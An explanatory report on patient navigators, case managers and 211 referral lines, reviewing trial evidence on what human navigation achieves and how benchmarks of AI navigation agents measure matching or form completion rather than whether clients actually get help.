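# What benchmarks miss when AI agents take over service navigation and case management

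## The work of navigators and case managers, and the AI agents proposed for it

Patient navigators and case managers help people get medical care, public benefits, housing and other services that are officially available but hard to obtain. In the United States, the 211 telephone helpline does a lighter version of the same work for anyone who calls. Developers now build AI systems for parts of this work, and researchers have begun to test them, mostly by checking whether the system picked the right service or completed the right record, which doesn't show whether the person then got any help.

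A hypothetical client has a suspicious spot on a lung scan, and her doctor has ordered a second test at a hospital forty miles away. She has no car, is two months behind on her electricity bill and has received a disconnection notice. *Design and Interim Recruitment Outcomes of a Multi-Modal, Multi-Level Patient Navigation Intervention*, which concerns lung cancer screening in the southeastern United States, lists transport, accommodation and lost wages among the costs of travelling for screening and follow-up. Financial assistance exists, but the programmes are fragmented and hard to get into, with cumbersome paperwork, and clinic staff report that they lack the time and knowledge to guide patients through them. Even if this client's county has a ride scheme and a fund for overdue bills, she has to find them while she waits to learn whether she has cancer, and then qualify, apply and turn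 up.

### Navigators, case managers and referral lines

A patient navigator is a worker, often not a clinician, who helps a patient get past obstacles to care such as transport, insurance, language or fear. *Reducing Disparities in the Burden of Cancer* reports no consensus on what navigation is or who navigators are, and cites a literature review's recommendation to define the navigator by purpose, as “someone who helps assist patients overcome barriers to care”. *Patient navigation programmes for symptomatic lung cancer patients* names four elements that programmes roughly share: identifying cases, detecting barriers, drawing up a personal plan to deal with them, and following up systematically. Because the barriers differ from patient to patient, *Patient Navigation and Time to Diagnostic Resolution*, a trial in the Tampa Bay area of Florida, places the one-to-one relationship at the core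 of the method. Its navigators were five paid lay workers. For the client with the scan, a navigator would ring her before the appointment, find out about the car, arrange a ride, and ring again if she did not arrive.

Harold Freeman, a cancer surgeon, started the first such programme at Harlem Hospital in New York in 1990. The year before, as president of the American Cancer Society, he had led national hearings on cancer among the poor. Freeman and Newman (2026) recount in *Surgical Oncology Heroes and Legends* that the main finding was that poor people of any race face significant barriers when they seek cancer care. The Harlem programme took on patients after a screening test had come back abnormal or suspicious, the same stage that the client with the scan has reached.

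Five-year survival among breast cancer patients then rose from 39% to 70%. *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation into Brazilian Portuguese of the 35 navigation metrics* reports that Freeman credited navigation together with free and low-cost mammography. The increase is weak evidence for navigation alone, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Earlier detection can also lengthen measured survival even when it does not postpone death. Still, the figure helped the idea of navigation spread. Congress passed a patient navigation act in 2005, and in 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, issued a rule to pay for navigation nationwide.

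A case manager, often a nurse or a social worker, assesses a client, plans services and follows the case over time. A navigator may concentrate on getting one patient to one test, while a case manager would include the ride, the bill, the test and its results in a single plan. The case manager is also responsible for noticing if the ride falls through.

Information and referral is much lighter work. A specialist matches a caller to listed services, usually without handling the case afterwards. 211 provides this service, and United Way Worldwide's *The Facts About 211* puts its total at 19 million referrals in 2025, a million more than in 2024. Housing accounted for 6 million referrals, utilities for 3.1 million, and food for 2.5 million. The utilities figure, which covers needs like this client's electricity bill, is double that of a decade earlier. The specialists use local directories that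 together list 1.6 million services and programmes, by United Way Worldwide's count. The annual totals count only referrals, so they do not show how many bills the services paid.

The field's professional standards, published by the membership body Inform USA (2024), divide a contact into five stages: opening it and establishing rapport, assessing the situation, checking that the specialist has understood it, giving information or referrals, and closing. After the call, a specialist should intervene when necessary, and with the client's permission, to help her obtain a service she is eligible for. The organisation should also try to follow up with people who are at risk or vulnerable. Appointment setting, initial case coordination and help with applications are optional. The occupations therefore overlap, since a 211 centre does a navigator's work when it books a ride, and navigators who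 hand over a leaflet with phone numbers are doing information and referral.

### Seven links from need to resolution

Job titles are a poor guide to what a client gets. It is more useful to follow the client through the chain of seven steps from having a problem to having it resolved.

| Link | What it means | The ride to the hospital | The electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The client has a problem that a service could ease | She cannot get to the second test | She is two months behind and faces disconnection |
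| Disclosure | She tells someone about it | She says that she has no car | She mentions the bill, perhaps only when someone asks |
| Match | Someone finds a service that fits her situation | A ride scheme covers her county and the hospital | A fund helps households at her income |
| Contact | She, or someone acting for her, reaches the service | She gets through to the booking line | Her application arrives with the right papers |
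| Acceptance | The service agrees to take her on | A driver is free that morning | The fund approves her and still has money |
| Help received | She actually gets the service, money or appointment | The car comes and takes her to the test | The fund pays the utility |
| Need resolved | The problem no longer exists at a stated later date | Sixty days on, she has made every visit the test led to | Three months on, the power is on and nothing is overdue |

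In the last two links, a client can receive help and still have the need. A fund can clear this month's arrears but leave her unable to pay next month's bill, so resolution requires a date. The client can also say no at any point, for instance because she does not want a stranger to drive her, which is different from a service failing her.

Getting from a client's need to its resolution takes six steps, one of which is matching the client to a service. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the previous one did, about 53% of clients reach resolution (0.9^6). Perfect matching would raise that share to about 59%. These numbers are invented, and real clients may go back a step, try a second service or find other transport. Still, many clients can end up without a result even when every one of them is matched to the right service.

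The point at which an organisation counts a need as met matters for the same reason. Inform USA's glossary defines a need as met when services are available and the client has a referral or information in hand. By that definition, the client's need for help with her electricity bill is met once she hangs up with the fund's telephone number, three links before any money reaches the utility. Under the profession's own standard, follow-up includes finding out whether the client received the service and, if not, why. But follow-up depends on the client's permission and on someone reaching her, while a referral is recorded as soon as a specialist makes it.

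### What AI agents do in this work in late 2026

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as databases, forms and messages. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agents broadly, as any system built on a language model that has some autonomy and access to tools. This definition includes ordinary consumer chatbots that can search the web.

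In referral search, an agent would ask the client with the scan questions and search a directory for a ride scheme, much as a 211 specialist does. It could also compare her income with the electricity fund's rules, fill in the application and follow up with the fund. In care-management outreach, the agent would make the first contact, calling or messaging patients on a hospital's or insurer's list. It would ask what might keep them from their next appointment and record the answers for a case manager.

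Schmitz and colleagues sort the burdens that agents might lift into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. For this client, the learning costs would be finding out that the fund exists and whether she qualifies. The compliance costs would be the form, the supporting papers and the deadline, and the psychological costs would be telling her story again to every new office and waiting without news. Schmitz and colleagues also collected 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand on a government service to AI. In almost all of them, people only had a language model write the text and then worked through the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see agents finding their own way through government websites, although a search for surges would miss any use too small to strain an office.

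Much of the present activity is people asking a general chatbot questions. Schmitz and colleagues report that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, a figure they take from Google's own usage research. That research, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), classified more than 14.6 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. In the United States, government services and civic obligations took up a share of non-work conversations almost twenty times as large as their share of people's time. About half of these conversations happened in the evening, at night or at the weekend, when a client with a disconnection notice would find most offices closed.

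Only a small part of this traffic resembles a case manager's work. Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, a post on Google's blog, reports that licences, fines, fees and taxes make up 40.1% of government and civic use, civic obligations 26%, government services 16.5% and social services 15.4%. Combined with the 1% figure, this means that very roughly one request in 650 concerns social services. Armstrong recommends Gemini for summarising eligibility criteria before a person applies for benefits. The data do not cover whether the applications succeed, and Iscenko and colleagues caution that a user may complete a conversation without accomplishing the goal behind it.

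Public bodies can also build their own agents. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), from the policy research organisation Urban Institute, is a guide for state and local agencies that want to do so, and one of its examples is a public chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. Inform USA already lists chatbots among the channels through which people may reach a referral service, though it prefers real-time answers and expects self-service channels to tell people how to reach a human specialist.

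If agents make applying easier, more clients may get past contact, and more of them could then fail at acceptance. Reports rose by 33% after Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, which Schmitz and colleagues cite as a precedent for how easier access affects demand. An agent that applied to the electricity fund on behalf of everyone eligible would increase applications without adding money to the fund.

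### How researchers test an agent

Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Trying out an unproven system on people who face disconnection would be hard to defend, so many tests use a simulated client, a language model instructed to play the person seeking help. The usual term in papers is “simulated user”.

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on service navigation, using 3,971 services from Indiana's public 211 directory. Each simulated client has a hidden profile, with a need and limits such as location, free hours and available documents. The agent asks questions, searches the directory and names a service, which ends the episode. One of the two main scores is an exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the stored answer. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a way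 to find agents' limitations, not as a live referral service or as proof that an agent is ready for use.

A score of this kind covers the chain from need to resolution only as far as the match. The profile supplies the need, and disclosure depends on a simulated client instructed to give the facts the agent asks for. An agent that names the right ride scheme for the client with the scan earns full marks, even though she may miss the scan because no driver is free. Other benchmarks begin and end at different points in the chain, and some end with a completed record or form instead of a named service. Readers can ask of each benchmark which of the seven links its score covers.

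## What human navigators do and what it achieves

In studies that timed patient navigators at work, the main tasks included making appointments, sitting with patients in waiting rooms, interpreting for them, making follow-up calls and recording what happened. Picking a service from a directory was not a main task. Researchers have also run trials to test whether this work helps patients, and the results depend a good deal on which outcome they measured.

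### How navigators spend their time

In *Time and Motion Study of a Community Patient Navigator*, Phillips, Tom and colleagues (2014) shadowed one navigator for three days in May 2013 and wrote down what she did minute by minute. She worked for a non-profit organisation in DuPage County, west of Chicago, with uninsured Spanish-speaking women whose breast tests had come back abnormal. Their log covers 1,315 minutes.

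| Task | Minutes | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanying patients to appointments | 335 | 25.5% |
| Computer work and email | 334 | 25.4% |
| Lunch, breaks and personal matters | 281 | 21.4% |
| Talking with colleagues about the work | 173 | 13.2% |
| Phone calls | 93 | 7.1% |
| Driving | 75 | 5.7% |
| Logging contacts with patients and clinics | 21 | 1.6% |
| Paperwork | 3 | 0.2% |

Accompanying a patient meant preparing her in the waiting room, interpreting between her and the doctor or technician, and discussing the visit afterwards. Phone calls took little time, but one call often led to several more. The navigator told one patient that she needed another mammogram before a doctor could drain a cyst, called the hospital to book both procedures, and then called the patient back with the appointment. When a different appointment fell through, the navigator waited in that part of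 town for the next one. She was out for 80 minutes, according to the log.

This describes one woman's job over three days that she chose as typical. *Patterns of task and network actions performed by navigators* (2014) draws on a much larger set of observations from the Patient Navigation Research Program, a group of cancer navigation projects funded by the US National Cancer Institute. Observers watched 34 navigators in nine programmes over 133 sessions of two to seven hours each, coding their activity in 15-minute intervals. The analysis found six patterns of work, which differed most in how long navigators spent with patients and how long they spent on medical records and documentation. Navigators also did much to keep the health system itself running smoothly, which the study describes as repair work on services that are otherwise inhospitable to patients.

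Phillips and colleagues report that navigators in that programme spent an average of 48% of their time on documentation and record review, and 15% on helping patients deal with clinicians. The DuPage navigator spent less than 2% of her time on logs and paperwork. Phillips and colleagues attribute the difference to research duties, which she no longer had. That is plausible, but she also had fewer records to read, because she worked outside any hospital and had no access to electronic medical records. An agent that took over the records could therefore save nearly half of a navigator's day in some programmes but only a few minutes in others.

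At Boston Medical Center, two bilingual lay navigators worked mostly by telephone with people whose doctors had referred them for a colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors can find and remove growths before they become cancer. Patients have to take a bowel preparation beforehand, miss work and find someone to escort them home. *Patient Navigation for Colonoscopy Completion*, by DeGroff, Schroy and colleagues, describes how the navigators checked that patients had picked up the preparation, went with them to the pharmacy if necessary, and later made sure they received their results. *Refining the Patient Navigation Role in a Colorectal Cancer Screening Program* analyses the navigators' records for 420 of these patients. The navigators spent an average of 44 minutes per patient, mostly on assessing barriers and needs, scheduling, reminding patients of appointments, explaining the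 procedure and arranging transport. Patients particularly valued emotional support and clear explanations.

Cancer treatment takes longer to navigate. *An Examination of Barriers to Cancer Care and Their Impact on Time* (Callahan, Hessler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the charts of 633 patients from three UCHealth clinics in suburban Colorado, covering six months in 2020 and 2021. The nurse navigators recorded an average of 3.06 barriers per patient and spent about three hours on each patient, including chart review, conversations and coordination. They spent an average of 240 minutes on patients with a transport barrier and 173 minutes on the others. They also spent more time on patients with pain, anxiety, fear, worry or trouble getting time off work or school.

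The same barriers were poor predictors of delay. Of the 79 that Callahan and colleagues tested, three had a statistically significant association with the time from diagnosis to treatment. Patients who were struggling with treatment decisions started treatment after 50 days on average, compared with 37 for the rest, while patients with worry or hearing loss started sooner than others. With 79 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four such findings, so these three are weak evidence. Callahan and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that navigators reduced delays by dealing with barriers. They may be right, because if a navigator arranged every ride, patients without a car would no longer start later than others. But every patient in the study had a navigator, so the results can't show whether lack of transport would have delayed treatment without one.

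In a smaller project at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, a navigator logged how long she spent on each barrier. *Implementation of a Theory-Based, Nonclinical Patient Navigator Program to Address Barriers* (Fleisher, Miller and colleagues, 2012) covers 44 newly diagnosed cancer patients, who had an average of 1.8 barriers each. Transport and insurance made up nearly 60% of the barriers, and 56% of all barriers took more than an hour. Transport was among the slowest to deal with, so finding the name of a ride scheme may be the quickest part of helping the client with the lung scan.

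Published papers don't describe everything navigators do. *Mapping variation in intervention design*, a review of 19 navigator programmes, identified 148 activities, 38 of which (26%) the reviewers learned about only by asking the programmes' researchers directly. The activities most often missing from the published descriptions were setting goals with patients and connecting them with billing staff or financial help. Developers who build an agent from the papers alone could leave out the step that deals with this client's electricity bill.

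### Tasks that go with a faster diagnosis

A time study records how navigators spend their day, but it can't show which tasks matter to the patient. In *What makes patient navigation most effective*, Gunn, Battaglia and colleagues (2017) tried to identify those tasks by combining observations from the Patient Navigation Research Program with its trial results. They correlated how often navigators did each task with how many navigated patients reached a diagnosis within 365 days, relative to patients without a navigator. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means sites where navigators did more of a task tended to have better results.

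Working directly with specific patients had a correlation of 0.679, and working with clinicians to move a patient's care along had 0.643. Helping patients with problems not directly related to the diagnosis, which for the client with the scan could be the electricity bill, had the highest correlation, at 0.714. Using medical records for purposes other than navigation had a correlation of −0.643. After reading the observation notes more closely, Gunn and colleagues concluded that help directed at particular patients improved care, while activities directed at the system did not.

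These four coefficients come from so few sites that one unusual site could change their order. The observations covered nine programmes, but the coefficients fit a rank correlation across only seven. With seven sites and no ties, a rank correlation must equal 1 − D/56, where D is the sum of the squared differences between each site's two ranks and is always even. Setting D to 16, 18, 20 and 92 gives 0.714, 0.679, 0.643 and −0.643. If seven is the right number, a coefficient would need to reach about 0.79 to pass the conventional two-sided 5% test, and none of the four does.

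Even a much larger sample could not establish cause, because nobody assigned navigators to tasks at random. Sites with light caseloads may have had time both to help with unrelated problems and to chase every overdue test. Navigators who spent hours on records may have worked in disorganised clinics, where patients would have waited longer anyway. Usual care also differed between sites, which affected how much a navigator could add. The study's time records are consistent with the hypothesis that helping with a client's other problems is part of what gets her to the test.

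### More tests completed, fewer very long delays

The Patient Navigation Research Program compared navigation with usual care in 10,521 people with abnormal breast, cervical, colorectal or prostate tests and 2,105 diagnosed with cancer or precancer, according to The ASCO Post, an oncology newspaper. Navigation made no difference in the first 90 days. Between 91 days and a year, navigated patients reached a diagnosis and started treatment at a faster rate. *Impact of patient navigation on timely cancer care* (2014) gives a hazard ratio of 1.43 for starting treatment (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.86), meaning that among patients still waiting, those with a navigator started treatment at a 43% higher rate. The benefit was greatest in the centres where patients under usual care waited longest.

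In two other studies, navigation also appeared to help mainly patients who still had no answer after about three months. The Tampa trial, *Patient Navigation and Time to Diagnostic Resolution*, randomised ten clinics with 1,039 eligible patients. The review *Cancer Care Delivery and Women's Health* reports that the trial's hazard ratio for diagnostic resolution was 0.85 in the first three months, with a confidence interval that included no effect, and 2.83 after that. *Navigating veterans with an abnormal prostate cancer screening test* compared 245 navigated men with 245 others and found no significant difference overall. The median time to diagnosis was 97 days for navigated men and 111 for the others. Among men still without an answer after 80 days, the medians were 151 days with navigation and 190 without.

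An obvious explanation is that most patients get their follow-up test within a few weeks with or without help, so navigators make a difference among those who would otherwise drop out. The late effects deserve some caution, though. In the veterans' study, the researchers chose to split the data at 80 days after seeing the two groups' curves cross around that point, which makes a later difference easier to find. *Impact of Patient Navigation on Population-Based Breast Screening*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that navigators doubled the likelihood that women had a screening test, but its findings on diagnosis were less encouraging. Navigators cut the average time to a diagnosis by about ten days but did not significantly raise the share of women who got one, and results varied widely between trials.

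Some of the clearest evidence on navigation comes from colonoscopy, because the outcome is a single event in the medical record. DeGroff and colleagues randomised 856 people in Boston, mostly Black or Hispanic and on low incomes, and analysed 840. Within six months, 61.1% of the navigated group had completed the examination, against 53.2% of the control group. That is one extra colonoscopy for about every 13 patients navigated, or roughly nine hours of navigator time at 44 minutes per patient.

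Administrative staff telephoned patients in the Boston control group to make the appointment, posted them instructions and a prescription for the bowel preparation, and rang again three days before the date. Software can already send reminders and instructions of this kind. Two navigators achieved the eight-point gain over this group by asking each patient what stood in the way of the appointment and then dealing with it.

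Gains are often larger. The Community Guide's *Patient Navigation Services to Increase Colorectal Cancer Screening and Advance Health Equity* reviews 27 studies and reports a median increase in screening of 13.6 percentage points. *Patient Navigation to Improve Colonoscopy Completion After an Abnormal Stool Test Result* tested a telephone programme at a Washington state health centre with 32 clinics, for people whose stool sample had shown a possible sign of cancer. Healio (2025) reported that among the 967 patients, 55.1% of those with a navigator and 42.1% of those without had a colonoscopy within 12 months.

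A navigator also has to reach the patient before she can help. In *Time to Follow-Up Colonoscopy After Positive Fecal Immunochemical Test*, another randomised trial, assignment to navigation nearly doubled the rate of colonoscopy and brought it forward by about three months. The navigator reached only 33 of the 58 patients assigned to her group, and 26 received navigation. Patients she reached had their colonoscopy after an average of 111 days, compared with 230 days for those she did not reach. The researchers interpret this as a “dose-response” effect, but people who answer the phone are probably also more likely to keep an appointment. Only the comparison between the randomised groups avoids this problem.

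### Camden and IMPaCT: when the patient's whole situation is the problem

The Camden Coalition in New Jersey took on a much wider task than getting someone to one examination. It identified the patients who used hospitals most and coordinated their medical care and social support, an approach that became known as “hotspotting”. Teams of nurses, social workers and community health workers (lay workers who usually come from the same neighbourhoods as their patients) visited people in the months after they left hospital, arranged outpatient care and linked them with social services. The programme had drawn national attention and spread to other cities before anyone tested it in a randomised trial.

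*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to a programme or a control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. Comparing only the programme's patients before and after they enrolled would have shown a fall in admissions of 38 percentage points, but the control group's admissions fell by a similar amount. People enter such programmes when their problems are at their worst, and many then improve without help. A developer who reports only how clients fared after they began using an agent could therefore credit the agent with improvement that would have happened anyway.

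The null result could mean that the teams failed to coordinate care, or that they coordinated it and this was not enough. *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the trial and found that coordination had improved, which favours the second explanation. One likely reason is a lack of housing and addiction treatment in the community, which coordination cannot supply. The Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial* adds that participation in SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy food, was higher among the Coalition's patients. So the teams do seem to have helped people get a benefit that was available, even though hospital readmissions stayed the same.

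IMPaCT, a community health worker programme from the University of Pennsylvania, has a better record, though it also has gaps. Its workers ask patients what they think they need to be healthy, then help them work towards that. Kangovi and colleagues randomised 446 hospital patients in *Patient-Centered Community Health Worker Intervention to Improve Posthospital Outcomes* (2014). Of those with a community health worker, 60% saw a primary care doctor soon after discharge, compared with 48% of the control group, but similar shares of both groups were readmitted at least once within 30 days. Their 2018 trial of 592 outpatients found no difference in self-rated physical health, its main outcome, but patients with a worker spent fewer days in hospital.

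### The Accountable Health Communities trial

By far the largest test of navigation for social needs is the Accountable Health Communities Model, which the federal agency that runs Medicare launched in 2017 and ended in April 2023. Beil, He and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Final Report*. Twenty-eight organisations across the United States screened more than a million patients on Medicare or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, for needs related to housing, food, transport, utilities and violence. Of those screened, 37% had at least one of these needs. Patients were eligible for a navigator if they had a need and had visited an emergency department at least twice in the past year, and 18% of those screened qualified.

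The Assistance Track, one half of the programme, randomly assigned people to an intervention group or a control group. Everyone received usual medical care and a summary of community services for their particular needs. The intervention group was also offered a navigator, who would assess the person's situation in depth, draw up a plan, make referrals and follow up until each need was resolved or proved impossible to resolve. The trial therefore measured what a navigator adds to a tailored list. The analysis of hospital use covers 50,899 people on Medicaid and 21,899 on traditional Medicare, about seven in ten of them in the intervention group.

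Beil and colleagues followed insurance claims for up to four years after screening. The table gives the difference between people who got the offer and those who did not. An asterisk marks weaker results, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

| Outcome | Medicaid | Traditional Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person per month | $45 lower (3%) | $111 lower (4%)* |
| Hospital admissions | 3% fewer | No significant difference |
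| Unplanned readmissions | 7% fewer | 7% fewer* |
| Admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent | No significant difference | 8% fewer* |
| Emergency department visits | No significant difference | 4% fewer |
| Primary care visits | No significant difference | 4% to 5% fewer |
| Specialist visits | 1% fewer* | 3% fewer |

The Medicaid saving comes to about $540 per person per year. Beil and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis of how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect. They found decisive evidence of lower spending in Medicaid and “substantial” evidence, the lowest positive grade, in Medicare. These effects are small, and detecting them took tens of thousands of people. Camden's result does not contradict them, because a 7% cut in readmissions there would have been about four percentage points, which is within the confidence interval of that 800-patient trial.

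The evaluators estimate that the whole programme produced net savings of more than $200 million. That total depends partly on the other half of the programme, the Alignment Track, where every eligible person got the offer and the organisations also worked to match local services to local needs. This track had no randomised control group, so the evaluators compared it with the Assistance Track's control group, after weighting the two to make them more alike. They found 7% lower spending in Medicaid, though this result is weaker, and no significant change in Medicare.

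The programme's designers expected all this to happen because navigators would get people's needs resolved. But in a survey of some participants about six months after screening, the two randomised groups reported similar rates of resolved needs. There was mixed evidence on whether navigators were better than the list at connecting people with services. Navigators told the evaluators that they struggled to track which organisations could take anyone new, and some communities did not have enough services to meet demand. The programme's funds could pay for navigators but not for food, rent or rides.

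### Why hospital use fell while needs persisted

Beil and colleagues offer several explanations, and the trial cannot settle which is right, because it randomised the offer of a whole package.

Trust is the hardest of them to check. Patients who trusted their navigator may have come to trust the health system more and made better use of it. Interviews support the idea that patients formed trusting relationships with their navigators. The claims data are little help because the evaluators' predictions allowed for either change in primary care visits, a rise if people engaged more or a fall if they became healthier.

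Reminders are a more concrete possible explanation. Some navigators, though assigned to help with social needs, also helped clients remember medical appointments, such as those for mental health treatment. The Boston colonoscopy trial, in which reminding and scheduling were among the main tasks, suggests that such help gets more people to their appointments. Medicare patients who were also in other payment schemes, some of which provide care management, had larger reductions in spending and hospital use, and navigation and care management may have reinforced each other. However, the evaluators did not know which of these patients received care management. And if reminders were the main cause, doctor visits should have increased, at least at first, but Medicare patients made fewer visits to both primary care and specialists.

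Partly met needs seem the best supported of these explanations. A navigator who arranges a ride to one appointment may keep a client out of the emergency department, but the client would still truthfully tell a surveyor that she has no reliable transport. The Medicare results fit this explanation. Emergency visits fell more among patients with transport needs than among other patients, while primary care visits fell less. Before the screening, patients with transport needs had cost Medicare $678 more per month than people with no needs, and no other single need was clearly associated with higher costs. Traditional Medicare does not pay for non-emergency rides, while Medicaid does in many states, so a navigator who found a ride would have made more difference to a Medicare patient.

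It is also possible that navigators resolved more needs than the survey recorded. The claims cover tens of thousands of people for up to four years, while the survey covers a subset at one point in time. People with chronic conditions were more likely than others to have their needs resolved, and they also had some of the larger reductions in spending, so the average could have hidden an effect confined to certain groups. An evaluation can therefore reach different conclusions about the same programme depending on whether it measures resolved needs or hospital use. Neither measure records the help people receive between reporting a need and having it resolved, such as one ride to the hospital.

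### What an agent would have to match

Navigators do best when a service has room and the difficulty is getting the patient to it. A hospital that offers colonoscopies can usually fit in one more patient, and a navigator can help her get there by explaining the preparation and finding an escort. Navigators do worst when the service itself is scarce, as housing and addiction treatment were in Camden. The standard "as good as a human navigator" therefore varies by setting and is low in some.

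In the Accountable Health Communities trial, organisations gave the control group a list of services for each person's stated needs, compiled from a database they had to update at least every six months. Many AI agents now produce something similar by asking a client about her needs and searching a directory, though agents in the HoosierHelp benchmark give only a single service. Nobody knows how much the list helped, because the trial had no group without one. But offering a human navigator as well made no measurable difference to whether needs were resolved after six months. An agent that resolved needs as often as those navigators might therefore have done no more than provide a good list. In Boston, by contrast, matching the navigators would mean getting eight more people in every hundred through a colonoscopy than phone calls and posted instructions did.

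## What current benchmarks of navigation agents test

Of the four benchmarks closest to navigation, HoosierHelp and Food4All end when the agent recommends a service, while χ-Bench and HealthAdminBench end with a completed record or form. None of them checks whether the person then receives help. The best scores in the four papers range from 28% to 96%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each test counts as a success.

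### HoosierHelp: one correct service for each need

In HoosierHelp (August 2026), the test built on Indiana's 211 directory, the simulated client starts by naming only a need, such as food or help with a utility bill. The agent has at most eight turns and two tools. One filters the directory by type of service, location, day and time, way of applying, documents the client can show, and eligibility. The other submits the agent's recommendation. An agent that describes the right service in a message but doesn't submit it with the tool scores nothing.

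The agent has instructions to ask about all the search criteria, a few at a time, before it searches. The scores therefore come from models given a good interview plan, which an ordinary chatbot would not have.

Half of the 240 conversations involve one need and half involve two. In half of the conversations, a service fits the client's first request. In the other half, none does, and the client has to accept another place, time or way of applying. To allow automatic scoring, the developers removed services whose records a program could not interpret, and built every case so that only one service is correct for each need.

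The client with the lung scan illustrates the two main scores. Suppose she lives in a small Indiana town, can apply only on Thursdays after five, and has a photo ID and her electricity bill to show. The stored answer is a search with exactly those details and the one fund that fits them. An agent that never asks when she is free might leave the schedule blank, get back four funds and happen to pick the right one. It would pass the service score ("Resource EM" in the paper) because it recommends the stored fund, but fail the search score ("Tool EM") because its search lacks the schedule.

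The best of the seven models tested recommended the right service in 162 of 240 conversations (67.5%). No model got the search right in more than 93 (38.75%), so the best model must have recommended the right service at least 69 times after a search that contained an error. Judged by the service score alone, those conversations are full successes. With a live directory, the agent that left out Thursdays could have sent the client to a fund that closes at four.

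The search score, by contrast, counts some searches as failures even though they would serve a client well enough. For example, the instructions forbid the agent to infer a county from a town, so a search that adds the client's county fails the exact match even if the right fund is among the results. The share of conversations in which an agent understood the client well enough to help her probably lies between the two scores.

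Most of the agents' errors were in what they entered into the search tool, and they rarely misused the tool itself. All kinds of models had trouble with schedules and ways of applying. For example, a client may mention that she works mornings, and the agent has to turn that into hours on particular days.

Scores fell sharply when no service met the client's first request. The simulated client has an alternative in mind but mentions it only if the agent finds nothing and then asks whether she could change the place, the time or the way of applying. One client wanted help with taxes on a Friday between 12:30 and 2:30, and nothing matched in the requested ZIP code. The client would have accepted the town of Rising Sun, but the agent, Qwen3.6-35B, didn't ask. It dropped the Friday requirement, then searched a whole county and recommended an office that matched neither the place nor the time.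 The search score fell most in such conversations, probably because the agent has to change one detail and keep all the others in a new search.

Scores also varied across the five types of client behaviour, each tested in 48 conversations. They were lowest when clients contradicted themselves, for instance by saying in a single reply that they did and didn't have a photo ID. Search scores in these conversations were often close to zero. A simulated client gives the true answer if the agent asks again, but the models rarely asked. Other clients ramble, lose patience or ask for something impossible, such as for the agent to pay the bill itself. One impatient client, who needed housing in Brazil, Indiana, told the agent to hurry up. GPT-4.1-mini then searched for Monday at noon, added a county the client had never mentioned and recommended the wrong service.

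Cooperative clients could miss out on services they requested too. One asked for food and for a public safety service, and gave a suitable time for each. Qwen3.6-35B recommended the police department and never searched for food. These examples come from small models, and the scripted clients only approximate real ones, but getting only one of two requested services is a familiar problem in human services.

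### Food4All: several acceptable services

*Food4All* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests food referrals using 686 food services from the same Indiana directory. A language model plays each of its 50 client profiles in six ways, from cooperative to self-contradictory, which makes 300 conversations. Because clients can often use more than one service, each profile has one to three acceptable services, and the agent passes if its recommendation includes any of them.

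Scores on Food4All are far higher than on HoosierHelp. In the Food4All paper's 2026 revision, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recommended an acceptable service in 96.33% of conversations and GPT-4.1 did so in 90.33%. But the two tests used different sets of models, and Food4All is easier to pass in several ways. Its clients name a location at the start and have one need each, and at least one service always fits their first request. An agent could give equally good help in both tests and get very different scores, so the gap doesn't show that agents are better at food referrals than at other kinds.

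Li and colleagues also recorded whether an acceptable service appeared anywhere in the agent's search results. With Qwen3-235B, one appeared in 94.33% of conversations, but the agent recommended one in only 68.67%. In 77 of the 300 conversations, the agent found a suitable food service but did not recommend it, a failure that a test of search alone would not have detected.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest but also asked the most questions, needing nearly six client turns per conversation, while GPT-4.1 needed just over three. Extra questions don't guarantee a better result, since GPT-4.1-mini took about five turns and scored slightly below GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues report the number of turns separately, and the referral score does not penalize longer conversations, though a real client may end the conversation before the sixth question.

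### χ-Bench: carrying a case through the records

Case managers spend much of their time working with records, and χ-Bench (also written CHI-Bench), a project led by the company Actava AI, covers that side of the job. *CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 tasks, 25 in each of three kinds of work. In prior authorisation, the agent works for a clinic and asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In utilisation review, it works for the insurer and decides on such requests. In care management, it contacts a high-risk patient, for example after a hospital stay, and draws up a care plan.

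The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications that contains only invented patients. It has 87 tools, 16 of which are for care management, and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on medical policy and office procedure. These counts come from the October 2026 version of the paper, and earlier reports give different ones. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the simulation and can last up to 30 minutes.

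In the five phases of a care-management task, the agent opens the case, reads the patient's chart, talks to her in a simulated phone call, carries out a formal assessment and writes the plan. Three of the 25 simulated patients are willing to enrol, seven are hesitant and 15 refuse at first. If a patient refuses at first, the agent passes only if she ends up agreeing. The plan must contain at least two nursing diagnoses, each linked to goals and actions. One example action in the paper is to arrange a first therapy appointment within 14 days. The episode ends when the agent finalises the plan, so the task doesn't test whether the patient gets that appointment.

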